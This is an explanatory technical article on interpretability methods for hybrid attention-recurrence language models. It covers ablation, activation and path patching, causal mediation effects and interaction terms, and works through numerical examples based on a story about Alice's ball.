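# Attributing Behavior to Attention or Recurrence in Hybrid Neural Networks

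## Hybrid networks and the two ways they carry information

A hybrid language model is a neural network that uses both attention and recurrence to carry information forward from earlier text. Like other language models, it reads a prompt as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a score for every token that could come next. Its attention layers look up earlier tokens directly. Its recurrent layers compress everything read so far into a fixed-size state, which they update at each new token. The transformer, the standard design since the late 2010s, uses attention in every layer. Developers of hybrids replace most of that attention with recurrence, mainly because attention requires a lot of computation and memory on long texts.

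Both kinds of layer can carry the same information. If a prompt mentions early on that Alice is in the garden, "garden" can reach the end of the prompt through attention, recurrence or both, so when the model correctly answers where she is, it is often unclear which of them carried the word. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) point out in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* that anyone who compresses a hybrid has to know which components it can do without, and that ordinary benchmark scores don't show this because they describe the model as a whole.

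### The residual stream

Each token in the prompt has its own running vector, a list of a few thousand numbers that researchers call the residual stream. It starts out as a learned vector for the token itself. Each layer then reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back:

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the vector that enters layer $l$, and $f_l$ is what the layer computes. Because each layer adds its output to this vector, an experimenter can delete one layer's contribution and the contributions of earlier layers will still reach later ones. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item. A higher logit means a higher probability.

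Much of what gets added comes from feed-forward components, which process one token's vector at a time and so cannot bring in information from elsewhere in the prompt. Token mixers bring in that information, since their output also depends on earlier tokens. A hybrid has two kinds of token mixer, attention and recurrence, and any information that travels from the word "garden" to the end of the prompt must pass through at least one of them.

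### Attention and the KV cache

An attention layer makes a key, a value and a query from each token's vector. The key works as a label, the value is the content filed under that label, and the query is a request. At token $t$ the layer compares its query $q_t$ with the key $k_s$ of every token $s$ up to that point, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted sum of the values:

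$$w_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad y_t = \sum_{s \le t} w_{t,s}\, v_s$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of a key. Because of the exponential, a key that matches clearly better than the others can receive nearly all the weight, which lets one layer retrieve a single token out of many thousands. Real layers run several of these lookups in parallel, in units called heads.

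To avoid recomputing old keys and values, the model stores them in the KV cache, which grows by one entry per token in every attention layer. In November 2026, Ai2, an American research institute, released a family of small hybrids called Olmicro. oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026) reports Ai2's estimate that the largest of them needs 1.55 GiB of memory for a context of 64,000 tokens, compared with 7.50 GiB for a model of the same size with attention in every layer.

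### Recurrence and the recurrent state

Mamba-2, the recurrent layer that Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, introduced, is a good one to learn from because its update fits on two lines. In the notation of Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, the layer first updates its state at token $t$:

$$m_t = a_t\, m_{t-1} + B_t x_t^{\top}$$

It then reads its output from the updated state:

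$$y_t = m_t^{\top} C_t$$

The recurrent state $m_t$ is a matrix that stays the same size however long the text gets. At each step, the number $a_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state remains. The layer then adds the matrix $B_t x_t^{\top}$, where the vector $x_t$ is the content the layer stores for token $t$ and $B_t$ is the address for that content. To read from the state, the layer multiplies it by another address, $C_t$. The layer computes $a_t$, $B_t$, $x_t$ and $C_t$ from the tokens, so what it keeps depends on the text.

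Unrolling the recurrence shows what a read returns:

$$y_t = \sum_{s \le t} (a_{s+1} \cdots a_t)\,(C_t \cdot B_s)\; x_s$$

This looks a lot like attention, with $C_t$ as the query, $B_s$ as the key and $x_s$ as the value. Dao and Gu name two differences, which are that the softmax (the exponential weighting) is gone and that a product of decay factors multiplies each match. The decay weakens older information. If $a_t$ is 0.99 at every step, a fact written 100 tokens ago comes back at 37% of its original strength, and at 0.9 almost nothing is left. Without the softmax, $y_t$ also contains some content from addresses other than the intended one, because a read address usually overlaps a little with them. A state with $N$ rows has room for at most $N$ addresses that don't overlap at all.

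Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the general limit in *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*. An answer can reflect no more information about the prompt than the model's accessible memory holds, and that amount grows with the length of the text for attention but stays constant for recurrence. In a small experiment, they found that a model with a state of 64 numbers got exact retrieval wrong 99.4% of the time, and that adding one attention layer reduced the error to zero. They note that the two models did not have equal memory budgets, since the attention layer added memory.

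Other recurrent layers differ in how they store and update their state. Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, write the general form as a transition applied to the previous state plus a contribution from the current token. Gated DeltaNet, the main alternative to Mamba-2, fits that form, but its transition first erases part of what the state already holds at the current token's address. RecurrentGemma, a Google model, keeps a plain vector and updates it element by element, so, as Kale and colleagues observe, it has no addresses for a query to match. A Mamba layer also contains a short convolution, which mixes each token with the few just before it. This complicates attribution, because removing the layer removes that local mixing as well as the long-term state.

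### How developers combine the two

In a sequential hybrid, each token-mixing layer uses either attention or recurrence, and the two kinds are interleaved. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B has 32 layers, which its model card describes as three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer, repeated eight times. Nvidia's Nemotron-H uses attention more sparingly. The 8-billion-parameter version has 52 layers, of which 28 mix tokens, and only four of those 28 use attention.

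A parallel hybrid puts both mixers inside the same layer. Falcon-H1-0.5B has 36 blocks, and in each of them attention and Mamba-2 read the same incoming vector. Leaving out the feed-forward part, Borobia and colleagues write the block as

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_{\text{attn}}(h_l) + f_{\text{ssm}}(h_l)$$

where "ssm" stands for state-space model, the family to which Mamba belongs. The arrangement affects how hard attribution is. In a sequential hybrid, an attention layer works on vectors that the recurrent layers just below it have already changed, so its output depends on theirs. Inside a parallel block, neither mixer has access to the other's output; that has to wait for the next block.

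The ratio of recurrent to attention layers varies a good deal. Borobia and colleagues cite a comparison of 72 trained models in which three to six recurrent layers per attention layer gave about the same recall as a transformer while using fewer computing resources. *M²RNN* (2026) uses seven to one and describes that as common practice in production models. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) studies versions of IBM's Granite-4.0-H with nine to one. The model card for *Kimi K3*, which at 2.8 trillion parameters is far larger than Olmicro, lists just under three to one. Qwen kept three to one for Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026.

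| Model | Arrangement | Recurrent layer | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | sequential | Gated DeltaNet | 24 | 8 | Qwen |
| Qwen3.8-27B | sequential | Gated DeltaNet | 48 | 16 | Qwen |
| Kimi K3 | sequential | KDA, a refinement of Gated DeltaNet | 69 | 24 | *Kimi K3* |
| Olmicro | sequential | Gated DeltaNet | 4 for each attention layer | | oaoage |
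| Nemotron-H-8B | sequential | Mamba-2 | 24 | 4 | Kale and colleagues |
| Granite-4.0-H (1B and 7B) | sequential | Mamba-2 | 36 | 4 | Zeng and colleagues |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | parallel | Mamba-2 | in all 36 blocks | in all 36 blocks | Borobia and colleagues |

As of late 2026, several major families of open-weight models are hybrids. Closed models are hard to count because their developers rarely publish a layer layout. Not every developer has switched. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) states that every Qwen-style hybrid tested for Mellum 2, a model for use inside code editors, was slower on short inputs than a pure-attention model of the same size. A short text has a small KV cache, so there is little to save, and the recurrent update takes more arithmetic than an attention step at that length.

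### One fact, two routes

Kale and colleagues test models on short stories. In one example, the ball belongs to Alice, Alice is in the garden, and the question is where the ball is. The question doesn't mention Alice, so the model must first identify her as the ball's owner. If the residual stream at the final token then carries a representation of Alice, the model still has to bring the information "garden" to that token.

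In the attention route, a lower token mixer first adds some information about Alice, the subject of the sentence, to the stream at the token "garden". An attention layer then computes a key from the information about Alice and a value from the information about the garden. It stores both in the KV cache, where they stay unchanged however long the story is. At the final token, the same layer computes a query from "Alice". The query matches the stored key, so the layer adds the garden value to the final token's stream, and later layers turn it into a high logit for "garden".

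On the recurrent route, a Mamba-2 layer at the token "garden" writes the product of an address for Alice and the content "garden" into its state matrix. When the story later says that Bob is in the kitchen, the layer adds Bob's entry to the same matrix, and each later token shrinks the whole matrix by its own factor $a_t$. At the final token, the layer computes a read address from "Alice". If Alice's entry is still recoverable, the result is mostly garden with a little kitchen mixed in.

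Both descriptions are idealized, and real routes tend to mix the two. In a model where three layers in four are recurrent, recurrence may well have carried the trace of Alice to the token "garden" in the first place. The attention layer's query may also depend on recurrence, as Zeng and colleagues found in Qwen3.5 and Granite. A "pathway" is a set of routes like these, and researchers define its boundary differently. Lee and colleagues define it by the memory that holds the information. Their attention pathway is whatever passes from the context to the question through the KV cache, and their recurrent pathway is whatever passes through the recurrent state.

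### Containing a fact and using it

Wherever one draws the boundary, a pathway can contain a fact without the model using that copy of it. The recurrent state might hold "garden" in readable form, but the model might never compute the address needed to retrieve it at the final token. Or one layer might retrieve it and later layers might not use it.

Researchers usually test whether an internal vector contains a fact by training a linear probe, a simple regression that predicts the fact from the vector. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the information is there, but later computation may not use it. Kale and colleagues found an example of this in twelve models. They trained probes to read the intermediate name (Alice, in the story above) from the final token's stream. Separately, they moved that stream into another prompt and measured how strongly it could still steer the answer toward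 Alice's location. The steering effect dropped at the layer that did most to turn the name into an answer, and it vanished in the three hybrids where this was the last attention layer. Yet the probe could still read the name after that layer in all twelve models. A successful probe on the recurrent state or the KV cache is therefore weak evidence that the state or the cache produced the answer.

### Changing a run on purpose

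Evidence about use has to come from changing something inside the network and measuring the effect on the output. The most direct way is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero, with its average or with its output on an unrelated text. For example, one can set a recurrent layer's output to zero while the model reads the Alice story and check whether it still answers "garden". Ablations differ in what they remove. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, Borobia and colleagues skip a whole layer, including its feed-forward part, so that $h_{l+1} = h_l$. Zeng and colleagues zero only the token mixer and leave the feed-forward parts running. A large effect from skipping the whole layer might vanish when only the token mixer is zeroed, so the two sets of results should not be compared directly.

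Activation patching replaces an internal value in one run (the recipient) with the value from a run on another prompt (the donor). For example, one can copy the final token's stream from a story that asks about Alice's ball into a story that asks about Bob's pen, and see whether the recipient now answers with Alice's location.

Clamping holds a component at its original output while something upstream changes. For example, one could apply the patch just described while clamping every head in the next attention layer to its unpatched output. Any change in the answer must then come through paths that bypass those heads.

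Accuracy can miss large changes in such experiments, because the right answer can lose most of its lead and still rank first. Researchers therefore often report the logit difference, which is the model's score for one answer minus its score for another. If "garden" has a logit of 14 and "kitchen" has a logit of 9, the difference is 5, and the model gives "garden" $e^5$, or about 150, times the probability of "kitchen".

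An ablation can leave the answer intact even when the ablated part normally helps produce it. Zeng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight word pairs, such as mango=wood, and asked for the partner of one word. They then zeroed the token mixers of the three consecutive recurrent layers just before the attention layer where retrieval first appears, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Next, they patched in the same layers' output at the final token from a prompt that asked about a different word, and the model answered that prompt's question in 99% of cases. In the normal run, then, those layers determined which pair the attention layer looked up, but when they were ablated, later attention layers recovered the answer. The ablation still reduced the logit difference between the right answer and a wrong one from 23.8 to 11.6. In the much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B, which lacks this backup, the corresponding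 ablation cut accuracy to 13%.

That backup made up for three layers out of 32. A hybrid's two memories could back each other up in the same way across the whole network. If "garden" is in both the KV cache and the recurrent state, and the model can answer from either, cutting off only attention or only recurrence may not change the answer. An experimenter who tries only one of the cuts would then get the same result as from a model that never used that memory.

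## What it means for an effect to pass through one pathway

Before we can say that an experiment missed a pathway's effect, we need to define that effect. Statisticians have worked on this problem for decades, mostly with questions about people, such as how much of a drug's benefit comes from the drug itself and how much comes from changes it causes in patients' behavior. In this example, behavior is a mediator, an intermediate variable through which a cause affects an outcome. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) defines effects through a mediator without assuming that the system is linear, so the definitions also apply to neural networks.

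### A graph with two mediators

Two versions of the story about Alice and her ball differ by one word. In story $x$ Alice is in the garden, and in the reference story $x^*$ she is in the kitchen. The question is still where the ball is. The causal graph has four variables. $X$ is the story, $A$ is everything the attention layers add to the residual stream, $R$ is everything the recurrent layers add, and $Y$ is the logit difference between "garden" and "kitchen" at the final token. Arrows run from $X$ to $A$ and $R$, and from both of those to $Y$. There is no direct arrow from $X$ to $Y$, because a change to an earlier word can only reach the final token through a token mixer.

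Let $x$ be the garden story and $x^*$ the kitchen story. When the model reads $x$, attention and recurrence take the values $A(x)$ and $R(x)$. When an experimenter sets them to $a$ and $r$, the model's output is $Y(a, r)$. An ordinary run on the garden story therefore gives $Y(A(x), R(x))$, while $Y(A(x), R(x^*))$ is the output the model would give if attention behaved as it does in the garden story and recurrence as it does in the kitchen story. This second output is a nested counterfactual, a hypothetical outcome that depends on values from different hypothetical situations.

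No prompt produces that combination, but it is easy to create in a network by running it on both stories, saving the internal values and combining them in a further run. Doing the same with human subjects is seriously difficult because, as Pearl notes, one would have to observe the same patients both with and without the treatment.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

The total effect is the difference between the two ordinary runs:

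$$TE = Y(A(x), R(x)) - Y(A(x^*), R(x^*))$$

The natural indirect effect through attention changes attention to its garden value and leaves recurrence at its kitchen value:

$$NIE = Y(A(x), R(x^*)) - Y(A(x^*), R(x^*))$$

The natural direct effect does the opposite. It changes the story but holds attention at the value it had in the kitchen story:

$$NDE = Y(A(x^*), R(x)) - Y(A(x^*), R(x^*))$$

"Direct" only means "not through the chosen mediator", so when attention is the mediator, the direct effect in this graph is the effect that goes through recurrence.

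The controlled direct effect also holds attention fixed, but at a value $a$ that the experimenter picks:

$$CDE_a = Y(a, R(x)) - Y(a, R(x^*))$$

Pearl illustrates the difference between natural and controlled direct effects with a treatment that helps a patient only in combination with aspirin. The patient takes aspirin only when treated. The natural direct effect of the treatment is zero, because it holds aspirin at the untreated level, which is none. If the experimenter gives the patient aspirin in both conditions, the controlled direct effect is not zero. An experimenter who zeroes all attention and compares the two stories is measuring a controlled direct effect, with $a = 0$.

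Suppose each mediator, which is really a long list of vectors, can be summarized by what it adds to the logit difference. In the garden story, attention adds 3 and recurrence adds 2. In the kitchen story, they add −3 and −2. The output is the sum, $Y(a, r) = a + r$, so the logit difference is 5 in favor of "garden" in the first story and 5 in favor of "kitchen" in the second.

| Effect | Calculation | Value |
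|---|---|---|
| Total | $Y(3, 2) - Y(-3, -2) = 5 - (-5)$ | 10 |
| Natural indirect, through attention | $Y(3, -2) - Y(-3, -2) = 1 - (-5)$ | 6 |
| Natural direct, which here means through recurrence | $Y(-3, 2) - Y(-3, -2) = -1 - (-5)$ | 4 |
| Controlled direct, with attention at zero | $Y(0, 2) - Y(0, -2) = 2 - (-2)$ | 4 |

The controlled direct effect would be 4 whatever value the experimenter picked for attention, and the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Both facts depend on the lack of interaction between attention and recurrence, meaning that attention adds the same amount whatever recurrence adds.

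Even in this simple model, ablation and patching give different results. Zeroing attention's output in the garden story lowers the logit difference from 5 to 2, and the model still predicts "garden". Replacing that output with the one from the kitchen story lowers the difference to −1, and the prediction changes. Ablation changes attention's output half as much as patching does, because zero lies midway between the output's values in the two stories.

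### When recurrence feeds attention

The graph so far treats attention and recurrence as separate, but in a hybrid recurrent layers feed later attention layers. The graph therefore needs an arrow from $R$ to $A$, and attention's value becomes $A(x, r)$. The change from "kitchen" to "garden" can now take three paths:

- $X \to A \to Y$
- $X \to R \to Y$
- $X \to R \to A \to Y$

The natural indirect effect through attention now covers the two paths that enter $A$. In *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, Wu, Bai and Cui (2026) describe the same structure in medical terms, with the indirect effect through a later mediator being the sum of a part that comes straight from the treatment and a part that comes through the earlier mediator. With recurrence as the mediator, the natural indirect effect covers the two paths that leave $R$. Both indirect effects therefore include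 $X \to R \to A \to Y$. The natural and controlled direct effects around attention cover only $X \to R \to Y$, and the direct effect around recurrence covers only $X \to A \to Y$.

To separate the three paths, one needs a path-specific effect, the change in the outcome when a changed input travels along chosen paths only. Pearl defines it by going through the graph one variable at a time. Each variable receives the new values along the chosen arrows and the reference values along all other arrows. For $X \to R \to A \to Y$ this gives

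$$Y\big(A(x^*, R(x)),\, R(x^*)\big) - Y\big(A(x^*, R(x^*)),\, R(x^*)\big)$$

The first term uses $R(x)$ inside attention but $R(x^*)$ in the direct contribution to the output, so recurrence has to take two values at once, one for each arrow that leaves it.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call the other arrows blocked, meaning that they behave as they would have without the change. Their example is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. They consider how AZT would affect survival if patients took antibiotics as though they had not received AZT. This effect is broader than the drug's direct effect because it includes other complications, but it leaves out the part of the indirect effect that passes through antibiotics. Avin and colleagues also proved that experiments on a population cannot recover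 some effects of this kind.

We can put numbers on the paths by keeping $R(x) = 2$ and $R(x^*) = -2$ but making attention depend on the recurrent value $r$. Attention now adds $1 + r$ in the garden story and $-1 + r$ in the kitchen story. On an ordinary run, it adds 3 and −3, as before.

| Paths that carry the change | Output | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| $X \to A \to Y$ | $(1 - 2) - 2 = -3$ | 2 |
| $X \to R \to A \to Y$ | $(-1 + 2) - 2 = -1$ | 4 |
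| $X \to R \to Y$ | $(-1 - 2) + 2 = -1$ | 4 |
| Both paths through $A$ | $(1 + 2) - 2 = 1$ | 6 |
| Both paths through $R$ | $(-1 + 2) + 2 = 3$ | 8 |
| All three | $(1 + 2) + 2 = 5$ | 10 |

The effect through recurrence has doubled from 4 to 8, but every value we could record on the two ordinary runs is the same as in the earlier model, so only an intervention can distinguish the two models. The effects through attention and recurrence add up to 14, more than the total effect of 10, because both include the 4 from the shared path.

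Assigning the shared path to only one of the mediators avoids the double counting. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* (Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues, 2015) describes two ways to do this. Either the earlier mediator gets every path through it and the later one gets the rest, or the other way around. In the example, attention is responsible for 2 of the 10 points under one convention and 6 under the other. Nothing about the model makes one convention more correct. With interactions, Daniel and colleagues count 24 ways to split a total effect among the paths through and around two such mediators.

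### Path patching

Path patching is the way to compute a path-specific effect in a network. Consider the smallest sequential hybrid, with one recurrent layer $f_R$ followed by one attention layer $f_A$. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, the final stream is

$$f_A\big(f_R(x) + x\big) + f_R(x) + x$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each route through the two layers. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, give each appearance its own copy of the input:

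$$f_A\big(f_R(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_R(x_1) + x_0$$

Setting all four copies to the same story gives the original network. Changing the story in $x_3$ alone affects only the route through recurrence and then attention. The copies $x_2$ and $x_1$ control the routes through attention alone and recurrence alone. The last copy, $x_0$, skips both layers, so at the final token it contains nothing about the rest of the story. These are the same paths as in the causal graph. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that this kind of patching is exactly Pearl's path-specific effect for a system without randomness.

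In practice nobody has to copy the network. For the route through recurrence and then attention, three runs are enough:

1. Run the garden story and save the recurrent layer's output, which is 2 in the example.
2. Run the kitchen story, but feed attention the saved output instead of the usual −2. Attention now adds $-1 + 2 = 1$. Save that.
3. Run the kitchen story once more with the recurrent layer's usual output of −2, and replace attention's output with the saved 1.

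The result is −1. The ordinary kitchen run gave −5, so the effect along this route is 4, as in the table.

Ordinary activation patching would not isolate it. Replacing the recurrent layer's output everywhere changes both what attention receives and what goes straight to the output, which gives 8. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) changed what one feed-forward layer of GPT-2 contributes directly to the logits, while the next layer still received the original value. Any change in the output was therefore due to the layer's direct contribution.

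*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) explains in general terms why this works. If every arrow in a causal graph gets its own variable, path-specific effects become ordinary interventions on those variables. The paper cautions that such variables may not mean anything in practice. For example, it is hard to imagine giving someone's liver one dose of a drug and their kidneys another. In a neural network, though, one layer passes another a list of numbers in memory, and an experimenter can overwrite that list for one receiving layer only.

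Path patching can also test a claim about which routes matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the textbook account of induction, the ability to continue a repeated phrase. For example, if a text has mentioned Nathan and the model reads "N" again, it should predict "athan". In the textbook account, one attention head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head uses those marks to find what followed the current token last time. The researchers kept the routes in this account, fed every other route into the later heads from an unrelated text, and measured how well the model still predicted the next token. In a two-layer transformer, the textbook routes explained 28% of what these heads do. Adding routes over several rounds raised this to 73.5%. So a list of routes can describe a mechanism correctly and still leave out most of the effect.

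### Four billion routes

In a network with skip connections, each layer doubles the number of routes, because a route can either go through the layer or skip it. Two layers give four routes, and $L$ layers give $2^L$, as Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) showed in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. The 32 token mixers in Qwen3.5-4B alone give about 4.3 billion routes. This count doesn't include the different tokens a route can visit.

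With so many routes, "the attention pathway" could mean several things. If it means every route that passes through at least one attention layer, it includes 99.6% of the routes, even though three-quarters of the model's layers are recurrent. The other 0.4%, or 16.8 million routes, avoid all eight attention layers and can pass through only the 24 recurrent layers. The recurrent pathway, defined the same way, includes even more routes than the attention pathway.

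The number of routes is a poor guide to the size of an effect, since most routes may carry almost nothing. When Veit and colleagues deleted one block from a 54-block image classifier, they broke half of its routes, but for most blocks accuracy did not noticeably change. The count does show, however, that requiring a route to touch an attention layer is a very weak condition.

### Three definitions of a pathway

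Researchers use at least three definitions of an effect passing through one pathway, often without saying which they mean. The definitions are easiest to state for attention, and swapping the roles of attention and recurrence gives the recurrent versions.

- **Contact.** The attention pathway is every route that passes through at least one attention layer.
- **Transport.** It is every route on which attention moves the information from the context to the question. Any route from a word in the story to the final token crosses from the story into the question exactly once, and on these routes an attention layer makes that crossing.
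- **Writing.** It is every route on which attention writes the answer, meaning that an attention layer is the last token mixer on the route. Feed-forward parts may still process the result.

A small sequential hybrid with a recurrent layer $R_1$, an attention layer $A_2$ and another recurrent layer $R_3$ shows how they differ. It has eight routes, and the one that skips all three layers carries no information from the story. The table shows which of the other seven belong to the attention pathway.

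| Layers on the route | Contact | Transport | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_1$ | no | no | no |
| $R_3$ | no | no | no |
| $R_1, R_3$ | no | no | no |
| $A_2$ | yes | yes | yes |
| $R_1, A_2$ | yes | if $A_2$ makes the crossing | yes |
| $A_2, R_3$ | yes | if $A_2$ makes the crossing | no |
| $R_1, A_2, R_3$ | yes | if $A_2$ makes the crossing | no |

On the route through $R_1$ and then $A_2$, either attention or recurrence might provide the transport. Attention provides it if the recurrent layer moves some information about Alice to the word "garden" within the story, and attention then brings the location to the final token. Recurrence provides it if the recurrent layer carries the location out of the story to the word "Where" in the question, although attention still writes the answer by copying the location from there to the final token.

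The transport and writing definitions assign each route to exactly one pathway. Under the contact definition, a route can belong to both pathways, so their effects can add up to more than the total effect, as the 6 and 8 do in the numerical example.

### Which experiment measures which definition

For the contact definition, one runs the kitchen story and replaces the output of every attention layer, at every token, with its output from the garden story. The recurrent layers recompute their outputs as usual. This gives the natural indirect effect through all attention layers together. To measure the remaining effect, one runs the garden story while clamping every attention output to its value from the kitchen story, so that the change can only travel along paths that avoid attention. Both experiments need stories whose tokens line up.

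The transport definition calls for an intervention at the boundary between the story and the question. At that point, everything the model can still use from the story is in the KV cache or the recurrent layers' memory, so those two memories can serve as the mediators. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov et al., 2026) introduces such an experiment, called state-swap. The model reads two contexts, $x$ and $x^*$, and then continues with a single question, using the KV cache $K$ from $x$ and the recurrent state $S$ from $x^*$. The output is the nested counterfactual $Y(K(x), S(x^*))$. The paper also includes a version that resets one of the memories instead of swapping it. The experimenter chooses the reset memory's value, so comparing two contexts under the reset would give a controlled effect.

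Swapping memories at the boundary doesn't show which pathway built them. If the answer matches the run that the KV cache came from, attention carried the information across the boundary, but recurrence may have been essential in preparing the keys and values.

For the writing definition, one can use path patching on the attention layers' outputs at the final token. This changes their contribution to the answer but not the input to later token mixers. Kale and colleagues use a related method, patching the final token's stream once just before a layer and once just after it. If the patch after the layer shifts the recipient much more strongly toward the donor's answer than the patch before it, the answer formed in that layer. In Nemotron-H-8B, the four attention layers account for 95% of this shift on a task with arbitrary keys and numbers, and 86% on stories with people and places.

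### A model in which the definitions disagree

Under the writing definition, attention performs most of the lookup in Nemotron-H, but which location it retrieves depends partly on recurrence. Kale and colleagues took a run in which the ball belonged to Alice and replaced the final-token outputs of several recurrent layers with those from a run in which it belonged to Bob. When they copied the resulting stream into a new story, part of the lookup moved from Alice's location to Bob's. This is an effect through recurrence under the contact definition, but an effect through attention under the writing definition, because attention still turns the name into a location.

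The experiment does not show whether attention or recurrence carried the owner's name from the story to the final token. Kale and colleagues replaced recurrent layers both before and after the attention layer after which a probe can first read the name. Attention may have carried the name to the final token, with recurrence only passing it from layer to layer there.

In the recurrent layers above the same model's last attention layer, the disagreement is reversed. Kale and colleagues ran a story in which Alice was in the garden and, at the final token, gave those layers the memory from a story in which Alice was in the kitchen and Bob in the garden. As a control, they used the memory from a matching story in which the two places were not swapped. Swapping the places multiplied the odds of "kitchen" against "garden" by 2.7 on average, and the odds rose in all 200 stories tested. The swap usually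 did not change the model's first choice, because attention had already made "garden" much more likely.

No attention layer comes after this point, so recurrence writes this part of the answer. The location also reaches the final token through recurrent memory, so recurrence is responsible for the transport as well. The contact definition may still attribute the effect to attention, because the vectors for the words of the story had passed through all four attention layers before the late recurrent layers stored anything about Alice. Any of those attention layers could have helped to link Alice to her location. Measuring how much of the effect depends on that contribution would require clamping attention while the model processes the story, but Kale and colleagues intervened only at the final token.

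## When one pathway can stand in for the other

In the numerical examples so far, the logit difference was the sum of the contributions from attention and recurrence. That is no longer true if either pathway can supply the answer alone. Attention then makes no difference while recurrence works, but a large difference when recurrence fails. This dependence is an interaction, the part of a joint effect that the sum of the separate effects doesn't account for.

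### Four runs and one number

In the transport sense, the two pathways are the KV cache for attention and the recurrent state for recurrence. A 1 means that a memory comes from the story in which Alice is in the garden, and a 0 means that it comes from a reference story that leaves out where Alice is. The kitchen story would be a worse reference because the mixed runs would then contain two conflicting places, and the result would depend on which memory overrides the other as well as on whether one memory is enough.

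Write $Y(a, r)$ for the output, with attention first. The interaction is

$$I = Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0)$$

Suppose both memories hold "garden" and the model answers correctly if at least one of them does. In logical notation, $A = R = X$ and $Y = A \text{ or } R$. Only $Y(0,0)$ scores 0 and the other three runs score 1, so $I = 1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$. Removing either memory from the garden run leaves the score at 1, and restoring either one to the reference run raises the score from 0 to 1.

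The opposite case is AND, where the model needs both memories. For example, the KV cache might hold the locations while the recurrent state holds the name of the ball's owner. Only $Y(1,1)$ scores 1, so $I = +1$. The table also includes a plain sum, in which each pathway contributes half a point.

| | OR | AND | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of removing either pathway | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Gain from restoring either pathway | 1 | 0 | ½ |
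| Interaction $I$ | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The gap between the first two rows is always the interaction. For attention, the removal effect is $Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)$ and the restoration effect is $Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)$. Subtracting gives

$$\big[Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)\big] - \big[Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)\big] = I$$

The same subtraction for recurrence gives the same $I$. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proved this identity for single components of a transformer. The paper calls the removal effect the "natural indirect effect", which can confuse readers of Pearl, who uses that term for the restoration effect.

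Interpretability researchers call removal "noising" and restoration "denoising". In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient, and warn that neither result implies the other. Most studies run only the removal test, which detects neither pathway in the OR case.

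### What the interaction depends on

Whether one pathway appears to stand in for the other depends partly on how the experimenter scores the output. In an earlier example, attention added 3 to the logit difference and recurrence added 2, and ablation set either contribution to 0. The logit differences are 5 with both pathways intact, 3 with only attention, 2 with only recurrence, and 0 with neither, so $I = 5 - 3 - 2 + 0 = 0$. If the experimenter instead scores the same runs by accuracy and counts the tie as a failure, the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and $I = -1$. The same network is therefore a plain sum when scored by logit difference but an OR when scored by accuracy. A hybrid that keeps its accuracy under either ablation may simply have started with a large logit difference.

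The choice of reference also matters. For a component and everything that bypasses it, Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive

$$I = \delta_M^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where $\delta_M$ is how far the change of prompt moves the component's output, $\delta_B$ is how far it moves the bypass, and $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the output across the four runs. The interaction is therefore small if the two prompts are nearly alike, and it is zero if the later layers act linearly.

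They tested this by ranking every attention head in GPT-2 small twice, once by the effect of removing it and once by the effect of restoring it, on a task in which the model must pick one of two names. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.919 when the reference prompt merely swapped the names. With three unrelated names it was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Using only near-identical prompts would miss some components. Both prompts in the swapped pair repeat a name, so patching between them reveals little about the heads that detect the repetition.

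Averages can also hide an interaction. If half the prompts behave like an OR and half like an AND, the mean interaction is zero, as it would be if the two pathways' effects simply added. Computing $I$ for each prompt and looking at the spread is safer.

Ablating layers instead of swapping memories adds a complication, because recurrent layers feed later attention layers. Suppose that recurrence only prepares attention's query and that attention writes the whole answer, so the graph is the chain $X \to R \to A \to Y$. Zeroing the recurrent layers, the attention layers, or both then breaks the answer. This is the AND pattern, even though only attention contributes directly to the output. An experimenter can distinguish the chain from a true AND by zeroing the recurrent layers while clamping attention to its original output. The model still answers correctly in the chain, but not in a true AND.

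### Dividing the credit

There are several ways to measure each pathway's share of the answer as a single number, and they give different results when the pathways interact.

An order-dependent decomposition restores the pathways one after the other and credits each with the gain it brings. Daniel and colleagues' two conventions for a path shared by two mediators raise the same problem of order. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a coalition, averages over all orders. With two pathways, attention's share is the mean of its restoration and removal effects:

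$$\phi_A = \tfrac12\big[Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)\big]$$

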